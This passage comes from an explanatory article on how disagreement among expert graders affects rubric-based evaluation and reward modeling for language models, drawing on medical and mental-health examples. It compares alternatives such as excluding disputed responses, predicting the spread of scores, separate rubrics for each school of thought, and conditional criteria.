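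Using a judge can remove experts' disagreement from the data altogether. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that what counts as "harmful" varies across legitimate viewpoints. Two psychiatrists may apply such a word differently, while a judge may apply the same reading every time.

### Alternatives to a single label

The simplest alternative is to keep only the criteria that experts agree on. As HealthBench's consensus subset shows, the remaining criteria do little to separate strong models. Agreement on criteria also doesn't guarantee consistent grading. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, experts agreed 93.9 percent of the time that criteria were valid, but that figure doesn't measure whether they would agree that a response meets them.

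Developers can exclude the responses that graders dispute rather than average their ratings. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical prompts, with two language models as judges. When the judges' ratings were averaged, the policy scored 30.7 on HealthBench, between its scores with each judge alone (29.6 and 33.8). Excluding the roughly 5 percent of responses on which the judges differed most raised the score to 34.7.

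That is only about a point better than using the better judge alone, and disagreements between language models may mostly be mistakes. But with two schools of experts, the method would exclude both the directive and the exploratory reply, because the schools are three points apart on each. Only the blend would remain, so the policy would learn nothing from the group and would keep its existing behavior on the most disputed questions.

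Supplying missing context may prevent some disagreements. If it reduced disagreement on the incomplete prompts to the rate on the others, disagreement across all the labeled prompts would fall from about 19 percent to 13. This estimate is optimistic, because Borgohain and Mariathas didn't test it by adding the missing facts and having physicians grade the responses again. The psychiatrists' interviews support the idea. One said of rating replies, "I might imagine a different person than you do."

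Writing fuller prompts takes expert time and could make training less realistic. Real users leave things out, and a model trained only on complete prompts would get little practice asking for missing information. Developers would still need some incomplete prompts, with criteria that reward asking the right question.

Experts may also appear to disagree because they have to pick one rating when several seem reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting raters mark every option they would accept. A psychiatrist who prefers the directive reply could then also mark the exploratory one as acceptable. In a test on toxic comments with five commercial models, the usual comparison with a single gold label selected a judge that performed 34 percent worse than the one selected by this method. However, most existing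 data contain only forced choices, so developers would have to collect new ratings.

A reward model can predict the spread of grades as well as the average. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, examined repeated ratings of responses' helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4. The ratings formed separate clusters for 28 percent of the responses, though a handful of ratings can look clustered by chance. The researchers built a reward model that generates many possible scores for each response. A policy trained with it scored 74.8 on the conversation test MT-Bench, compared with 73.6 for one trained with the best conventional reward model they tried.

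That small gain doesn't show that knowing the spread helps in training, because Wang and colleagues use the mean score when they need a single reward. When choosing among finished responses, they also tried subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean, which improved the results by less than 0.4 points. In the two-school example, the same subtraction would lower the directive and exploratory replies to 2.9 and leave the blend at 4.0. Penalizing disagreement would therefore favor the blend more strongly than averaging does.

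Fine-tuning a model to predict the spread also takes thousands of items with repeated human labels, according to *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025). In HealthBench, 94.1 percent of the cases have grades from only two physicians each, which is too few to reveal two camps on any one case.

Comparisons between responses aren't enough either. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove this for one common kind of model in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. If every response's average score and standard deviation doubled, the model would predict the same choices. Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two labels, which record whether a response meets a low standard and whether it meets a high one. In their experiments, other models supplied these labels, so a developer who wanted experts' labels would have to pay for them.

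Developers who know which schools of thought the experts belong to can give each school its own rubric. Experts may not apply the same standard even when they share a rubric. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that experts using the same detailed rubric still applied different assumptions and thresholds. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) suggests reporting a score for each stated perspective and treating the spread between them as information. This works well for evaluation, because a developer learns more from seeing a 5 from one school and a 2 from the other than from seeing only the average of 3.5.

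Using a separate rubric for each school of experts makes training harder, because rewarding one policy under both rubrics for the same prompts amounts to averaging them again. The developer has to train a separate policy for each school or tell the policy which rubric applies. Separate rubrics also divide a limited supply of experts, and sorting those experts into schools takes many more than three raters.

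The last option is to make the preferred reply depend on the user's situation. Jafari and colleagues note that replies that escalate too readily may fail people who have little access to professional care, while replies that escalate too little may fail people in acute crisis. A rubric can account for this with conditional criteria. Some requirements in Bentley's rubric, such as encouraging the user to be with another person, already apply only when the risk is immediate. The clinicians' good agreement suggests that such conditions are workable, though the study didn't test them separately.

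But the policy may misread the situation. Suppose half of users need the directive reply and half need the exploratory one, and that the right reply is worth 5, the wrong one 2 and the blend 4. Choosing between the two replies is better than always giving the blend only if the policy chooses correctly more than two thirds of the time. If the wrong reply could lead to a death, the policy would have to be right far more often. It seems sensible to require a particular approach only when the message makes the user's situation clear, and to accept the blend otherwise.

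When there is no emergency, such as when a patient is weighing two treatments, a reply can also set out several views and leave the choice to the user. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to do this. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model can appear more balanced just by listing more views, so the reward has to check that each view has real support.

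### Judgment that experts can't put into words

All of these alternatives assume that experts can explain what they value. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares rubric grading with direct comparison of legal work, suggests that this may not hold for qualities such as persuasive force and strategic judgment, which experienced attorneys recognize but find hard to list in advance. Comparing two pieces of work also took about 40 percent as long as rubric grading.

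In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried to recover such knowledge from what experts do. In earlier interviews, expert mathematics tutors had described three steps for responding to a child's mistake. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o real conversations with replies from both novice and expert tutors, and had it work out the experts' approach. GPT-4o then wrote better replies when given this approach than when given the three steps from the interviews. The approach also brought novice tutors closer to the experts' level.

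The guidance mainly captured how experts communicate, which people may find especially hard to describe. GPT-4o also scored the replies, so it may have favored guidance in its own style. As a partial check, experienced tutors rated 40 conversations to compare with its scores.

Developers could have a model propose criteria from experts' actual replies and then ask the experts to correct them, a method similar to Meta's use of published writing to build rubrics. This could recover points the experts forgot to mention, but it wouldn't settle a dispute between schools of thought. If half the example replies were directive and half exploratory, the model might well propose criteria for a blend that none of the experts practices.

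### Who selects the experts

Adding one psychiatrist from School 1 to the two-school panel would raise the directive reply's average to 4.0, level with the blend, and lower the exploratory reply's to 3.0. If the developer used the median, as ELBench did, the directive reply would win with a 5, whereas the exploratory reply would win if the added psychiatrist came from School 2. Whoever recruited the third psychiatrist would therefore decide what the policy learns, even though the replies and the rubric stayed the same.

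High agreement doesn't remove this influence. Bentley's six clinicians all worked for one employer, trained together and received feedback as they went. One psychologist and two counselors or therapists rated each conversation. The panel split two to one 113 times, and the psychologist was the dissenter in only 7 of those splits. If all three raters had been equally likely to dissent, the psychologist would have dissented about 38 times. The psychologists may have been more accurate, or the training may have taught everyone their standard, and high agreement is compatible with either explanation.

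Jafari and colleagues recommend that developers disclose which perspectives shaped a system. They also question whether clinicians should be the only experts, since patients, caregivers and peer support workers may have different ideas of a good reply. Including these groups would probably lower agreement further, but they can judge some things specialists can't, such as whether a frightened family would understand the advice about a stroke well enough to act on it.
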